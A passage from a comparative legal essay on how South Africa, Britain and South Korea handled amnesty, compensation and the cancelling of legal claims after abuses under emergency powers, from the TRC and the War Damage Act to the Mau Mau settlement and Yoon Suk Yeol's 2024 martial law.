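When the white government and the African National Congress negotiated the end of apartheid, the security forces wanted a general amnesty. The interim constitution of 1993 promised them an amnesty but left the terms to the new parliament, which made it conditional. Each person had to apply separately and describe each act. If the act was a serious abuse, a committee of the truth commission held a public hearing at which victims could oppose the application and have their lawyers question the applicant. Applicants had to disclose everything relevant and show that they had acted for a political purpose and that the act was not out of proportion to it, but they did not have to apologize.

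About 7,100 people applied for amnesty, many of them ordinary prisoners with no political case to make. The committee refused most applicants and granted amnesty to about 1,200. The often-cited figure of 849 dates from November 2000, before the committee had finished.

An amnesty ended both criminal and civil liability. If a policeman confessed fully to killing an activist, her family could sue neither him nor the state that had employed him. Relatives of murdered activists, including the family of Steve Biko, asked the Constitutional Court to strike this down. The court refused in 1996. It accepted that the amnesty took away a basic right, but it thought that perpetrators would not talk without it, and that Parliament could choose to help victims through a general programme of reparations instead of leaving each of them to sue. The families therefore lost an enforceable claim before any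 such programme existed.

The obvious criticism of South Africa's amnesty is that murderers went free and their victims suffered for it. Defenders reply that not every murderer would have been tried without it. The old security forces were still armed in 1994, and without some amnesty there might have been no peaceful election. Trials were also slow and uncertain. In 1996 a court acquitted the former defence minister, Magnus Malan, after a long and expensive case about a massacre. And unlike Argentina's generals, who got their amnesty without disclosing anything, South African applicants revealed things that no prosecutor would have discovered, including where they had buried people.

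I find this reply fairly convincing about the bargain as Parliament designed it, but it depends on a threat.

A policeman had a reason to confess only if he expected to be prosecuted otherwise. Few generals applied for amnesty, and they turned out to have little reason to fear prosecution.

### Thirty thousand rand

The report of South Africa's commission, which the broadcaster SABC has put online, describes both Argentine laws and their link to civil-service pay. It recommended a similar scheme for South Africa but based the sum on what an ordinary household lived on. Each victim would receive about 17,000 to 23,000 rand a year for six years, with more for large families and rural areas. The total would be around R3 billion over the six years.

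The government did not respond until 2003, when President Thabo Mbeki announced a single payment of R30,000 (about $4,000) to each of some 22,000 people. This was between a fifth and a third of what the commission had recommended. Mbeki argued that people had not joined the struggle for money, and the government preferred to spend on housing and services for all poor South Africans. That is a serious argument in a country where apartheid had harmed nearly every black citizen. But the amnesty had also taken away the right of some of the commission's victims to sue, a loss most black citizens had not suffered.

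The payments also went only to people the commission had identified as victims. Anyone who missed the deadline for statements, perhaps because they lived far from an office or were afraid to talk, got nothing. Khulumani, a large survivors' organisation, has campaigned for decades to reopen the list. Money was available, since the fund Parliament set up for reparations still held nearly R2 billion in the early 2020s. In Argentina, by contrast, new claimants could keep coming forward, and a report to the government's human rights office counted as much as one to the commission.

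### The inquiry into blocked prosecutions

People who did not get amnesty were supposed to face trial. The commission gave prosecutors about 300 cases, but they took only a handful to court. In the best-known case that never went to trial, security policemen had murdered four activists, the Cradock Four, in 1985. The amnesty committee found that the men who applied had not told the whole truth and refused them amnesty. The state never tried them, and all have since died.

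Lukhanyo Calata, whose father Fort was one of the four, and other relatives and survivors sued the government over these failures in January 2025. They asked for R167 million, mostly to pay for investigations, inquests and private prosecutions. As part of a settlement with them, President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a judicial inquiry that May, according to the Presidency. The settlement did not resolve the claim for damages, and there is no report that the families have received any.

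The inquiry, under the retired judge Sisi Khampepe, has to establish whether anyone stopped the investigations or prosecutions. *Justice Suspended in South Africa* (JusticeInfo) reports that hearings began on 11 February 2026 with evidence from families and former heads of the prosecution service. Calata presented evidence that John Jeffery, then deputy justice minister, had said in 2017 that the lack of prosecutions was part of the negotiated settlement of the early 1990s. *'No Political Decision' to Halt Apartheid Prosecutions* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Jeffery denied this in July.

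Other senior figures have denied interfering. Mbeki blamed the prosecutors (Sokutu, 2026, *'The NPA should take full responsibility for failing TRC victims and families'*). His former justice minister, Brigitte Mabandla, denied telling a senior prosecutor to stop (Thamm, 2026, *Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denies instruction to halt post-TRC prosecutions*). Mbeki and another former president, Jacob Zuma, had earlier tried to have Khampepe removed, but the Constitutional Court dismissed their application on 31 August (Thamm, 2026, *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe*).

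Even if nobody gave an order, the families have a strong complaint. The state took away some victims' right to sue and promised to try perpetrators who stayed silent, then tried hardly anyone for about twenty years. It makes little difference to the families whether ministers or prosecutors were to blame. They will wait longer to find out, because Ramaphosa extended the inquiry for the third time on 26 November 2026. SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026) gives the new deadline for its report as 31 May 2027. Canada's Emergencies Act fixes the deadline for an inquiry, so a prime minister could not have extended it this way.

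### Section 37

South Africa's current constitution prohibits indemnities in their old form. Under section 37 of the South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), no law that authorises a state of emergency, and nothing done because of one, may permit "indemnifying the state, or any person, in respect of any unlawful act". If police torture a detainee during an emergency, neither the president's regulations nor an emergency law can cancel his claim, even if the officers thought they were saving the country.

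Other parts of the section make such a claim easier to bring. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last no more than three months, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of the members. Any competent court can rule on whether the emergency and the measures taken under it are valid. The state must tell a relative or friend of each detainee about the detention and, within five days, publish the detainee's name and place of detention. A court must review the detention within ten days and release the detainee unless holding him is still necessary to restore peace and order. Under these rules, the man from Sangre Grande, who spent 68 days in prison without seeing a magistrate, would have had a hearing within ten days.

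This is an advance commitment that is harder to cancel than Canada's, which is an ordinary statute. Changing section 37 requires the agreement of two-thirds of South Africa's National Assembly and six of the nine provinces, and the section also forbids emergency laws that depart from it.

But section 37 gives victims much less than the Canadian law does. Its ban on indemnity protects only claims over unlawful acts. If the police lawfully detain twenty people to stop one bomber, the other nineteen have no such claim, whereas Canada would have to compensate them. The section also sets no amount or date for payment. A torture victim would still have to sue and prove his case, as Earl Elie and Dominic Pitilal did over their arrests in Trinidad.

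A future parliament might also try to get around the ban by waiting until after an emergency to pass an indemnity. The acts of 1961 and 1977 came after the events they covered, and lawyers for the state could argue that an indemnity passed a year after an emergency is not a consequence of declaring it. A court would probably reject this argument, since the constitution separately guarantees access to the courts. The drafters needed an exception for amnesty, so a schedule to the constitution preserves the truth commission's power to grant it.

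South Africa has not yet tested section 37's protections, which include the vote every three months and the ban on indemnities. *Riots in SA*, a note by the law firm Webber Wentzel on the unrest of 2021, points out that the country had not had a state of emergency since apartheid. In 2020 the government handled COVID-19 under disaster law, a choice that a constitutional scholar criticises in Cityscapes' *the constitution in crisis*. The Bill of Rights still applied in full, so people could challenge the restrictions in court. But section 37's protections apply only if the government declares a state of emergency, and it can often get the powers it wants from another law.

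## Britain: compensation won in court and cancelled by Parliament

South Africa put its ban on indemnities into a constitution that an ordinary majority cannot change. Britain has no such constitution, so its Parliament can cancel a court ruling against the government by a simple majority, and judges then have to apply the new law. An oil company lost its compensation this way in 1965, and since 2023 British governments have tried to stop payments to people the state interned in Northern Ireland. Britain did pay thousands of Kenyans who had survived colonial detention camps, although no court ever held it liable to them.

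### The oil installations at Rangoon

In March 1942, the day before Japanese troops occupied Rangoon, British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations nearby so that Japan could not use them. The general who gave the order acted lawfully under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without a statute. Few people doubted that the decision made sense. This was close to a pure case of a justified wrong, though the victim was a company that lost property rather than a person who lost their liberty.

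After the war, Burma became independent and refused to pay for war damage. Britain gave British-owned firms there about £10 million to help them rebuild, and Burmah Oil got about £4.75 million of this. Ministers called the payment final but did not ask the firms to sign a release, mostly because the firms still had cases in the Burmese courts. Burmah Oil lost its case there in 1960 and sued again in Scotland, where it had a registered office and the time limit was 20 years.

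A government lawyer then wrote to the company. He thought it would probably lose, but warned that if it won, ministers would introduce a law to defeat its claim.

Burmah Oil won its case in April 1964, when the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three to two that the Crown must pay for property it destroys under the prerogative, unless the destruction counts as battle damage. Lord Reid, quoted in a digest of *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate*, borrowed a distinction from Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist, between damage that an army does deliberately, as a precaution, and damage that the fighting forces on it. If gunners shell a house to drive out enemy soldiers, the owner gets nothing. Blowing up an oil installation to weaken the enemy's future war effort is a deliberate precaution, so the owner has a claim.

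Lord Radcliffe dissented. He pointed out that no British court had ever ordered such a payment, and he thought the decision belonged to those who "fill and empty the public purse". Hansard for 25 March 1965 also quotes his argument that a country may lose a war, or win it and face urgent rebuilding, so it may be impossible "in advance to mortgage the public treasury" to claims for full compensation. This is a serious objection to any advance commitment, but it is much weaker for small emergencies. Canada could have compensated everyone whose account it froze in 2022 at negligible cost to its budget.

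### The War Damage Act

The Conservatives had sent the warning letter, and the Labour government that replaced them carried out the threat. Hansard's *War Damage Bill* records how Niall MacDermot, a Treasury minister, put the case to the House of Commons early in 1965.

MacDermot argued mainly that paying an oil company's shareholders in full would be unfair to other victims of the war. Millions of people had suffered, and the country could afford to compensate each of them for only part of their losses. A war widow's pension could be far smaller than the damages a court would award the widow of a man killed in a car crash, and he could not see why the shareholders should be paid in full before the war widow. The claims were also large. Burmah Oil and eight other claimants wanted about £84 million with simple interest, or nearly £160 million with compound interest. An opposition member replied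 that Burmah Oil now expected £30 million at most.

He also thought the judges had drawn an arbitrary line. If a commander blew up a factory to block tanks, the owner would get nothing, but if he blew it up because the enemy could use it, the owner would get full compensation. If the commander waited for the enemy to capture the factory and then bombed it, the owner would again get nothing.

Changing the law after the event is usually unfair because people have relied on the old law. MacDermot answered that nobody had done so here. The company had not given up its installations in the hope of compensation, and the general had not ordered their destruction because he expected the Crown to pay. MacDermot said that nobody thinks about these questions in such a situation.

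Many critics would have accepted the new rule for future wars but objected to applying it to existing claims. Lord McNair, an international lawyer, led this opposition in the Lords. Since 1947 people had been able to sue the Crown much as they would sue anyone else. According to Hansard's report of the committee stage, McNair argued that this right would lose its value if the Crown could stop a case it was losing. He also objected that ministers had in effect told the judges beforehand that they would overrule a decision in the company's favour, and he feared that foreign governments would cite the bill when they confiscated British property. Selwyn Lloyd, a former Conservative chancellor who had been party to the warning, urged the government to negotiate instead.

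The Lords removed the retrospective parts of the bill, but ministers asked the Commons to restore them, and the final Act included them. The *War Damage Act 1965* abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys in a war, or when war is expected, whenever the damage happened. It also required courts to dismiss any pending claim as soon as either side asked, and Burmah Oil received nothing more.

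MacDermot's argument about fairness justifies limiting Burmah Oil's compensation but not cancelling its claim, because Parliament could have capped the payment at the share that other victims got. Ministers replied that the company had already received such a share. An official committee had assessed its losses at £17 million, and it had received £4.75 million, over a quarter of that, whereas Britain had contributed about an eighth of claims in Malaya and a sixth in Borneo. If these figures are right, the company had done reasonably well, and the government could have argued this in the courts, which had not yet decided how much to award.

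His remark that nobody thinks about compensation in an emergency also gives reason to doubt that a promise of redress will make officials more careful. But people did think about it in Borneo. The Anglo-Saxon Petroleum Company's oilfields there could not be defended, so the company agreed a contract with the authorities before Japan entered the war. It destroyed the oilfields itself. Lord Shepherd, who took the bill through the Lords, put Britain's contribution at a fifth of the rebuilding cost, a smaller share than Burmah Oil received. The contract may still have helped the company in ways this figure does not show, and there was no twenty-year dispute over whether the company had a claim.

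The Act covers only property losses in war, so in theory the 1964 ruling still applies if the Crown uses the prerogative to destroy property in a peacetime emergency. In practice the ruling would rarely help anyone, because modern governments mostly use statutory powers, and the Crown generally cannot rely on the prerogative where a statute deals with the same matter.

### Five elderly Kenyans

The Kenyan claims were about torture, which no emergency could justify. On 20 October 1952 the governor of Kenya, Sir Evelyn Baring, declared an emergency to suppress the Mau Mau, an armed movement against British rule. The emergency lasted until January 1960. Officials could detain suspects without trial, and from 1953 they built camps to hold them. In *Statement to Parliament on settlement of Mau Mau claims*, Hague, then foreign secretary, acknowledged that many detainees never had a trial and that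 the authorities never proved their links with the Mau Mau. He added that the Mau Mau had killed more than 2,000 people.

Five former detainees sued the British government in June 2009. Paulo Nzili said his captors had castrated him. Jane Muthoni Mara said a guard trying to make her confess to taking the Mau Mau oath had sexually assaulted her with a bottle while a British officer watched. Wambugu Wa Nyingi had survived the beatings at Hola camp in March 1959 that killed eleven men. A doctor examining the bodies found him alive among them.

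At first, the government argued mainly that the claimants were suing the wrong defendant. Kenya's colonial administration was legally separate from the government in London and had ceased to exist in 1963. Mr Justice McCombe agreed in July 2011 that its liabilities had not passed to Britain at independence. But he let the claimants argue that Britain was responsible for its own part in the abuse. From June 1953 a British general had commanded all the security forces in Kenya, and the Colonial Office in London knew of many complaints. British courts refuse to hear evidence obtained by torture. In the High Court's *Mutua & Ors v The Foreign & Commonwealth Office* (2011), McCombe wrote that it might seem "dishonourable" for them also to refuse to hear a claim that the government had failed to prevent torture.

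In June 1957 colonial Kenya's Minister for Legal Affairs described how guards were treating detainees and proposed amending the regulations to make that treatment lawful. McCombe was surprised that anyone thought such a mild change in wording could do this.

### The files at Hanslope Park

The government's next defence was that the claims were about fifty years too late. In England, people normally have three years to sue over a personal injury, but a judge can lift the limit if that would be fair to both sides. The government pointed out that the ministers, governors and generals who had made policy were dead, so nobody could explain what they had known or meant. The claimants replied that the documents were enough.

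They could say this partly because of files the government had overlooked. David Anderson, a historian advising the claimants, had noticed that about 300 boxes of papers sent back from Kenya seemed to be missing. Edward Inglett, a Foreign Office official, eventually traced them to Hanslope Park, a government site in Buckinghamshire. The boxes contained complete minutes of the War Council that ran the campaign, and the papers of a committee that handled serious complaints against the security forces from 1954 to 1959. The colonial administration had routinely sent the committee's papers to London. The Foreign Office later disclosed that it also held thousands of files from other former colonies.

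Without the Hanslope papers, the claimants would have had a weaker answer to the argument about dead witnesses. McCombe did not accuse the government of hiding the files from the court, and he praised its search for documents once the case began. But historians had needed the files long before then, and nobody outside the government could have asked for a file without knowing it existed.

On 5 October 2012 McCombe allowed the claims of Nzili, Nyingi and Mara to go to trial. In the High Court judgment, *Mutua & Ors v FCO* (2012), he thought the papers could give a very full picture of what officials in London and Kenya had done. The claimants also had good reasons for the delay. They were poor farmers with little education, and until 2003 Kenyan law had banned the Mau Mau and made it dangerous for veterans to organise. At the hearing, the government's barrister accepted that all three had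 been tortured, so only Britain's responsibility remained in dispute.

The other two claimants got nothing from this ruling. One had withdrawn. The other, Susan Ngondi, had died without leaving a signed statement or medical report, and the government had not admitted that anyone mistreated her. The law also barred claims about abuse before June 1954, however strong the evidence. Mara was assaulted in July 1954, so she qualified by a few weeks.

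### Regret without liability

The government appealed, but settled in June 2013 before the appeal was heard. It agreed to pay £19.9 million for 5,228 claimants, including their legal costs. Reuters (2013) reported that £13.9 million of this was for the claimants, or about £2,600 each. The remaining £6 million presumably went mostly to lawyers. Each claimant's share was worth roughly 4,100 US dollars, a fifth of what Japanese Americans had received more than twenty years earlier, though many of the Kenyans had suffered far worse treatment.

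William Hague told Parliament that Britain recognised that Kenyans had suffered torture "at the hands of the colonial administration" and sincerely regretted it. He promised to support a memorial in Nairobi. But he still denied that Britain was liable and said the settlement set no precedent for other colonies. The Independent reported that he withheld an apology on lawyers' advice.

Hague's statement was clearer about the facts than many apologies are. He named the wrong, condemned it without excuses and told the victims that the state believed them. But he attributed the torture to a colonial administration that no longer existed, which let him condemn it without accepting responsibility, and an official apology has to do both. Gitu wa Kahengeri, who led a veterans' association, still welcomed the deal as the beginning of reconciliation, according to BBC News' *Mau Mau torture victims to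 receive compensation*, though its correspondent called the wider reaction in Kenya muted.

One could defend the settlement as the best that very old people were likely to get. At trial they might have lost, and if they had won, the government could have appealed again and some of them would have died waiting. Britain could presumably have passed another War Damage Act to block their claims, but a law against torture victims in their eighties would have been much harder to defend than one against an oil company, and it would have faced a challenge under human rights law that did not exist in 1965.

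### Why 40,000 others failed

The settlement covered only the clients of one law firm, Leigh Day. By then another firm, Tandem Law, had signed up more than 8,000 Kenyans, and over 40,000 people eventually joined a separate action. UK Human Rights Blog's *Kenyan “Mau Mau” claim dismissed* (2018) reports that the hearing took 223 days.

Their claims were subject to the same time limit, and this time the judge, Mr Justice Stewart, refused to lift it. In August 2018 he dismissed the first of 25 test cases, ruling that a fair trial was no longer possible after more than fifty years. The Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal that October, and the wider action failed.

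Stewart's decision conflicts with McCombe's less than it may seem to. The government had admitted that Nzili, Nyingi and Mara were tortured, so their trial would mostly have been about policy, which was well documented in the archives. Without such an admission, a court has to decide whether a particular guard beat a particular person in, say, 1955. War Council minutes would seldom help with that, and the guard is probably dead. A judge could reasonably refuse to guess. But this means the state helps determine who can sue it when it chooses, for its own reasons, what to admit.

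Many people also had no injury that the law recognised. In May 2018 the court rejected the argument that fear alone is an injury, according to Deka Chambers' *Kimathi & Others v Foreign & Commonwealth Office [2018] EWHC 1305 (QB)* (2018). Judges can lift the time limit only in personal injury claims, so they could not lift it for someone who had lived in terror for years but had no lasting injury.

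A tariff would have avoided most of these problems. Paying £2,600 each to 40,000 more people would have cost about £104 million, and probably less, because some claims would have failed even under generous rules of proof. That was a lot of money for the Foreign Office but not for the British state, which had already spent heavily on its legal defence. Britain made each Kenyan prove an individual case against a government that held most of the surviving records, whereas Argentina let a family rely on an old report to an official commission.

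### Internment and the Adams ruling

The Northern Ireland government introduced internment without trial on 9 August 1971, hoping to break the IRA. Soldiers arrested more than 340 men that morning, many on out-of-date intelligence, and had to release about a hundred of them within two days. By the time internment ended in December 1975, the authorities had held nearly 2,000 people.

The British government took direct control of Northern Ireland in 1972 and replaced the old internment rules that November. Under the new rules, the Secretary of State could make an "interim custody order" against anyone he suspected of involvement in terrorism. The order expired after 28 days unless the authorities referred the case to a commissioner, who decided whether detention should continue.

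Officials detained Gerry Adams under such an order in July 1973. Adams, who later led the republican party Sinn Féin, has always denied belonging to the IRA. He twice tried to escape, and in 1975 courts convicted him of attempting to escape from lawful custody. More than thirty years later, he learned of a 1974 legal opinion in the government's archives that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered each order himself. William Whitelaw, who was Secretary of State in July 1973 and also took part in the Claudy cover-up, had not considered Adams's case, and a junior minister had made the order.

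Under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case about a factory that the government had requisitioned in wartime, junior ministers and officials can normally act in a Secretary of State's name. On 13 May 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the principle did not apply to the order detaining Adams. Under the rules, the Secretary of State could make such an order and a junior minister could sign it. Lord Kerr thought this suggested that Parliament had meant to let junior ministers sign orders but not make them. He also thought that detention without trial was serious enough to deserve the Secretary of State's personal attention, and saw no evidence that this would have overburdened him. Adams had therefore never been in lawful custody, and the court quashed his convictions.

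His detention was therefore a rule-breaking act, like the arrests of Earl Elie and Dominic Pitilal in Trinidad. But the ruling helped only people held under the 1972 rules whose cases the Secretary of State had not considered. A man whom soldiers picked up by mistake in August 1971 could not rely on it.

### Blocking the payments

Adams applied for state compensation for victims of miscarriages of justice. Northern Ireland's justice department refused, but in April 2023 the High Court in Belfast ruled that the refusal was wrong. Hundreds of other former internees were seeking damages.

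Parliament responded that September in a law about the legacy of the conflict. One section declared that interim custody orders had always been valid even if a junior minister made them. Another barred damages claims that depended on the Supreme Court's ruling, including those already before the courts, and miscarriage-of-justice payments on the same basis. Like MacDermot in 1965, ministers said they were restoring the law as everyone had understood it.

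The case for cancelling the compensation is stronger than it may sound. The Supreme Court found that the wrong minister had approved Adams's detention, not that he was harmless or that the evidence against him was weak. Whitelaw, who should have made the decision, might well have approved it too. A junior minister answerable to Parliament had looked at the case, and a commissioner had to review any longer detention. Supporters of the law thought it offensive to pay large sums to suspected terrorists over a technical fault when many people injured or bereaved by terrorism had received very little. They also feared that the ruling would cast doubt on thousands of other decisions that junior ministers take for their superiors.

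This last fear did not require the government to cancel compensation, because Parliament could have clarified the Carltona principle for the future. The argument about suspected terrorists depends on treating suspicion as proof. Some former internees surely had been involved in violence, but the state had chosen not to try them, and the law blocked payment to the innocent as well. The requirement that a senior politician consider each case was one of the few protections internees had. The government's own lawyer had warned it in 1974, when many of the people concerned were still in detention, and it could easily have reviewed their orders then.

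In February 2024 the High Court in Belfast declared the main parts of these provisions incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property and the right to a fair hearing. A government needs very good reasons to change the law during a case in which it is the defendant, and the judge did not think it had them. Burmah Oil could not make this argument in 1965, because British courts could not yet apply the Convention directly. Even now, such a declaration does not cancel a statute, which stays in force until the government or Parliament changes it.

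Labour, which came to power that July, at first accepted the ruling. In December 2024 it proposed repealing both sections through a remedial order, a quick way to amend a law that breaches the Convention. Opponents complained that this would let Adams claim compensation. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the Commons that he would look at "every conceivable way" to prevent such payments. The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill, which the government introduced in October 2025, contained clauses meant to establish that junior ministers had always been able to make custody orders. MPs approved a revised remedial order in January 2026, but the bill was supposed to settle the argument about internees.

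Like the War Damage Act, the clauses in the bill remove the legal basis of a claim after a court has recognised it. Former internees could challenge these clauses under the Convention too, and might win another declaration, but they would receive no money from it, and Parliament could again decide how to respond. Britain could use legal devices that make repeal harder, but it had none in place for Burmah Oil or the internees.

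## South Korea: redress for martial law in 1980 and 2024

South Korea's Constitutional Court, unlike British courts, can strike down a law that takes away somebody's claim to compensation. In 2021 it struck down a law that barred victims of the 1980 martial law from suing once they had accepted compensation. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in 2024, and within eight months a judge had ordered him to personally compensate 104 citizens. They got a judgment far sooner than the victims of 1980 did, but it seems that none of them has been paid yet.

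### Gwangju and the generals

In October 1979 South Korea's intelligence chief shot and killed the authoritarian president, Park Chung-hee, and the government declared martial law in most of the country. General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army that December. On 17 May 1980 he and his allies pushed the cabinet into extending martial law nationwide. They closed the universities, banned political activity and arrested opposition leaders.

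Students in the south-western city of Gwangju protested the next day. Paratroopers beat and stabbed protesters and bystanders, and on 21 May troops fired into a crowd. Residents seized weapons and drove the army out, but it retook the city on 27 May. By the official count about 165 civilians died, and dozens more disappeared.

Chun was president until 1988, so for most of the 1980s the victims would have had to seek redress from the man responsible. His successor, Roh Tae-woo, was another of the generals behind the takeover. Roh was president when the National Assembly passed a compensation law in August 1990, which may help explain why the victims got money before anyone went on trial.

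A special act of 1995 made the trials possible by suspending the time limits for prosecution. Critics called this retroactive punishment and challenged it in the Constitutional Court, as Lee (2009) recounts in *The Korean Constitutional Court and Kwangju Massacre*, but the act survived. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a life sentence for Chun and 17 years for Roh, and treated the extension of martial law as part of an insurrection. The ruling gave the people of Gwangju an official finding that the generals had been the rebels. A pardon freed both men that December.

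Chun died in 2021 without ever apologising. In a memoir he had called a priest a liar for reporting helicopter gunfire over Gwangju, and in 2020 a court gave him an eight-month suspended sentence for defaming the dead priest. The reporter Yoon Jamin's *Jeon Du-hwan First Trial Sentenced to '8 Months Imprisonment, 2 Years Probation'* says victims' groups thought the sentence too light.

### A payment that settled everything

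The 1990 law covered people who had died, disappeared or been injured, and their heirs. The Supreme Court's judgment *2023다285162 손해배상(국)* (2026) lists three kinds of payment: compensation, medical support and living support. A committee decided each applicant's amount, and those who accepted it received the money. One man received about 99 million won in 1994, roughly $120,000 at the time.

By agreeing, he also gave up his right to sue. Under Article 16, an applicant who consented to the payment counted as having made a "judicial settlement", an agreement reached before a judge that has the force of a final judgment. Although he had never been to court, the law treated him as having settled every claim connected with the events in Gwangju. When he later sued over his mental suffering, two courts ruled that he had already settled that claim.

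Governments have a reasonable motive for such clauses, since a state that pays thousands of people wants to know what the total will be and to avoid paying for the same loss twice. But the Gwangju law had no provision for mental suffering in its calculations, so the committee could count lost income or a hospital bill but not the suffering caused by torture.

The Constitutional Court relied on this gap on 27 May 2021, when it held unanimously that the state could not treat a payment as settling a claim for mental suffering if the payment included nothing for it. In 2018 it had ruled the same way on a similar clause in a compensation law for the wider democracy movement. Both rulings were narrow, and claims for losses that the payments did cover remain settled. A legislature can therefore ask claimants to give up a claim in exchange for money, but only if the money is for that claim. Canada's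 much broader release would be hard to defend under this test.

The man with the 99 million won got a new hearing. In 2023 the Supreme Court went further in cases under the democracy movement law. According to Choi, in *Victims of Past Cases Who Received Compensation Can Also Claim Damages*, the justices let people sue again even if a court had already dismissed their claims because of the clause.

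### Three hundred thousand won a day

The first award after the ruling came 41 years after the killings. One plaintiff, a Mr Lee, had been shot in the leg by soldiers and then held for 49 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"State Must Compensate 5·18 Victims," Court Recognizes After 41 Years*. Another, a Mr Nam, had spent 217 days in custody and died of the after-effects in December 2019, seventeen months before the ruling.

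A much larger group sued in November 2021. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the Supreme Court had confirmed awards of 43 billion won, or $30.6 million, to 854 victims and relatives, an average of about $36,000 each. The lower courts had worked out what was in effect a tariff:

- 300,000 won (about $210) for each day of arrest, detention or imprisonment
- 5 million won for an injury that left no disability
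- 30 million won for a disabling injury, plus 15 million for each further 5 per cent of lost capacity to work

At the daily rate, 217 days in custody come to 65 million won, or about $46,000, in addition to the payments of the 1990s. The rate is more than ten times what Japanese Americans received per day. But the list depends only on evidence that was available in 1990, so the National Assembly could have put a similar list into the original law and spared the victims three decades of waiting and a second lawsuit.

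Judges do not always stick to the daily rate. In 1980 the authorities arrested a man without a warrant and held him for 93 days. In November 2026 a court raised his award from 42.5 million won to 65 million, more than twice what the daily rate would give. Edaily's *'1980년 계엄' 불법구금 피해자 배상 늘어* (2026) reports that he had little direct evidence of ill-treatment, but the court inferred it from his own account and what is known about the period. In the second Kenyan case, a British judge faced similar gaps in the evidence and refused to guess what had happened.

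### The relatives' own grief

The heirs of someone who died in Gwangju can inherit that person's claim, and they also have their own claim for the loss of a husband or child. When fifteen relatives sued over their own losses, the government argued that they had sued too late. South Korean law normally gives people three years to sue once they know about the harm and who caused it, and these families had known since at least the early 1990s, when the committee paid them.

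The Gwangju High Court agreed with the government in 2023. According to *Supreme Court clears way for 5·18 families to sue the govt* (2026), the court reasoned that the compensation law had never covered the relatives' own grief, so the settlement clause had never applied to it and nothing had stopped them from suing decades earlier.

This is logical but asks too much of the families. A widow who took the money in 1993 would have had to work out that a clause that appeared to settle everything did not cover her grief, and then persuade a court of it. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court more realistically held that the families could not in practice have sued before the 2021 ruling, and it sent their claims back to the High Court. It ruled the same way in another case that June. But if the three years run from the 2021 ruling, they ended in May 2024, and relatives who had not sued by then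 may have permanently lost their claims.

### Six hours in December

Late on 3 December 2024, Yoon announced martial law on television. His decree banned all political activity, and soldiers went to the National Assembly to keep its members out. Enough members got in anyway, some by climbing the fence, and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours in total.

The first citizens sued on 10 December, asking for 100,000 won each (about $72) for the fear and distress Yoon had caused them. The Asia Business Daily reported that about 10,000 people had expressed interest in joining such claims within three weeks.

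On 25 July 2025 Judge Lee Seong-bok of the Seoul Central District Court awarded all 104 plaintiffs the full amount. Financial News' *Martial Law Caused Fear, Anxiety, and Shame to the People* (2025) sets out his reasons. The constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable national emergency, but Lee found that people had been going about their ordinary lives, with no fighting and no disorder that kept officials or courts from working. Yoon had also not notified the National Assembly, which the law required him to do. Lee concluded that Yoon had intentionally broken the law and was liable under Article 750 of the Civil Act, the ordinary rule that someone who wrongfully harms another must pay compensation.

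Lee then had to decide whether the plaintiffs had suffered any harm. He did not require them to produce medical records. He thought it clear from common experience that citizens who watched these events had felt fear, anxiety and shame, and that 100,000 won was justified "at the very least".

This is the weakest part of the judgment. Financial News reported that plaintiffs normally need medical or psychological evidence to prove mental harm, and that some lawyers doubted the ruling would survive. A court had earlier dismissed a damages claim against another former president, Park Geun-hye, over a corruption scandal. In Britain, judges told the Kenyan claimants that fear alone was not an injury. The amount is also hard to reconcile with the Gwangju awards, because someone who watched martial law on television for an evening would get a third of what a court gave for a day in military custody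 in 1980.

### Two years later

Yoon appealed four days after the judgment. The plaintiffs could have collected the money at once, but in August 2025 the court suspended enforcement until the appeal verdict, on condition that he deposit 100,000 won for each of them. No verdict had been reported by early December 2026.

Other claims have followed. On 18 August 2025 a lawyer sued Yoon and his wife, Kim Keon Hee, on behalf of 12,225 people, seeking 100,000 won for each, according to Bernama's *12,000 Citizens Seek Compensation From Ex-Presidential Couple Over Martial Law* (2025). A claim by 23 people in Gwangju was scheduled for a first hearing that October, and a group of organisations sued Yoon and his defence minister over small businesses' losses. None of these cases has a reported outcome. In November 2026, 46 citizens lost a claim against Yoon's former party. They alleged that its floor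 leader had obstructed the vote to end martial law by changing his members' meeting place, but Seoul Shinmun's *추경호, 계엄 해제 방해 입증 부족* (2026) reports that the court found too little evidence of intent.

The criminal cases should help the people suing Yoon. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and the appeal court is due to rule on 26 January 2027. *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나* (Hong, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026, in the former prime minister's case, the Supreme Court held for the first time that the martial law was an insurrection. On 4 December an appeal court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in a separate case for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law. These rulings will make it hard for him to argue in the civil courts that he was honestly mistaken about whether there was an emergency. The plaintiffs will still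 have to show that their distress deserves compensation.

### Making the president pay

The usual argument for making the treasury pay does not fit the claims over December 2024. If the harm is a fright that the whole country shared, the treasury would be compensating taxpayers with their own money. An order against Yoon at least makes the person who caused the harm pay for it. It also records that he wronged the ordinary citizens who brought the case, as well as violating the constitution.

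How much the damages mean to the plaintiffs depends partly on Yoon's attitude. Money that a defendant pays under a court order he is fighting is hardly an apology. The day after he was sentenced to life in prison, Yoon did apologise to the public for the harm martial law had caused, but Financial News' *Yoon, Given Life Sentence, Voices Deep Doubts About Appeal* (2026) reports that he still could not accept that sending in troops was an insurrection. The opposition party he had tried to silence, by then in government, called the civil judgment "a victory for the people", though Yoon's supporters presumably saw it as a partisan win.

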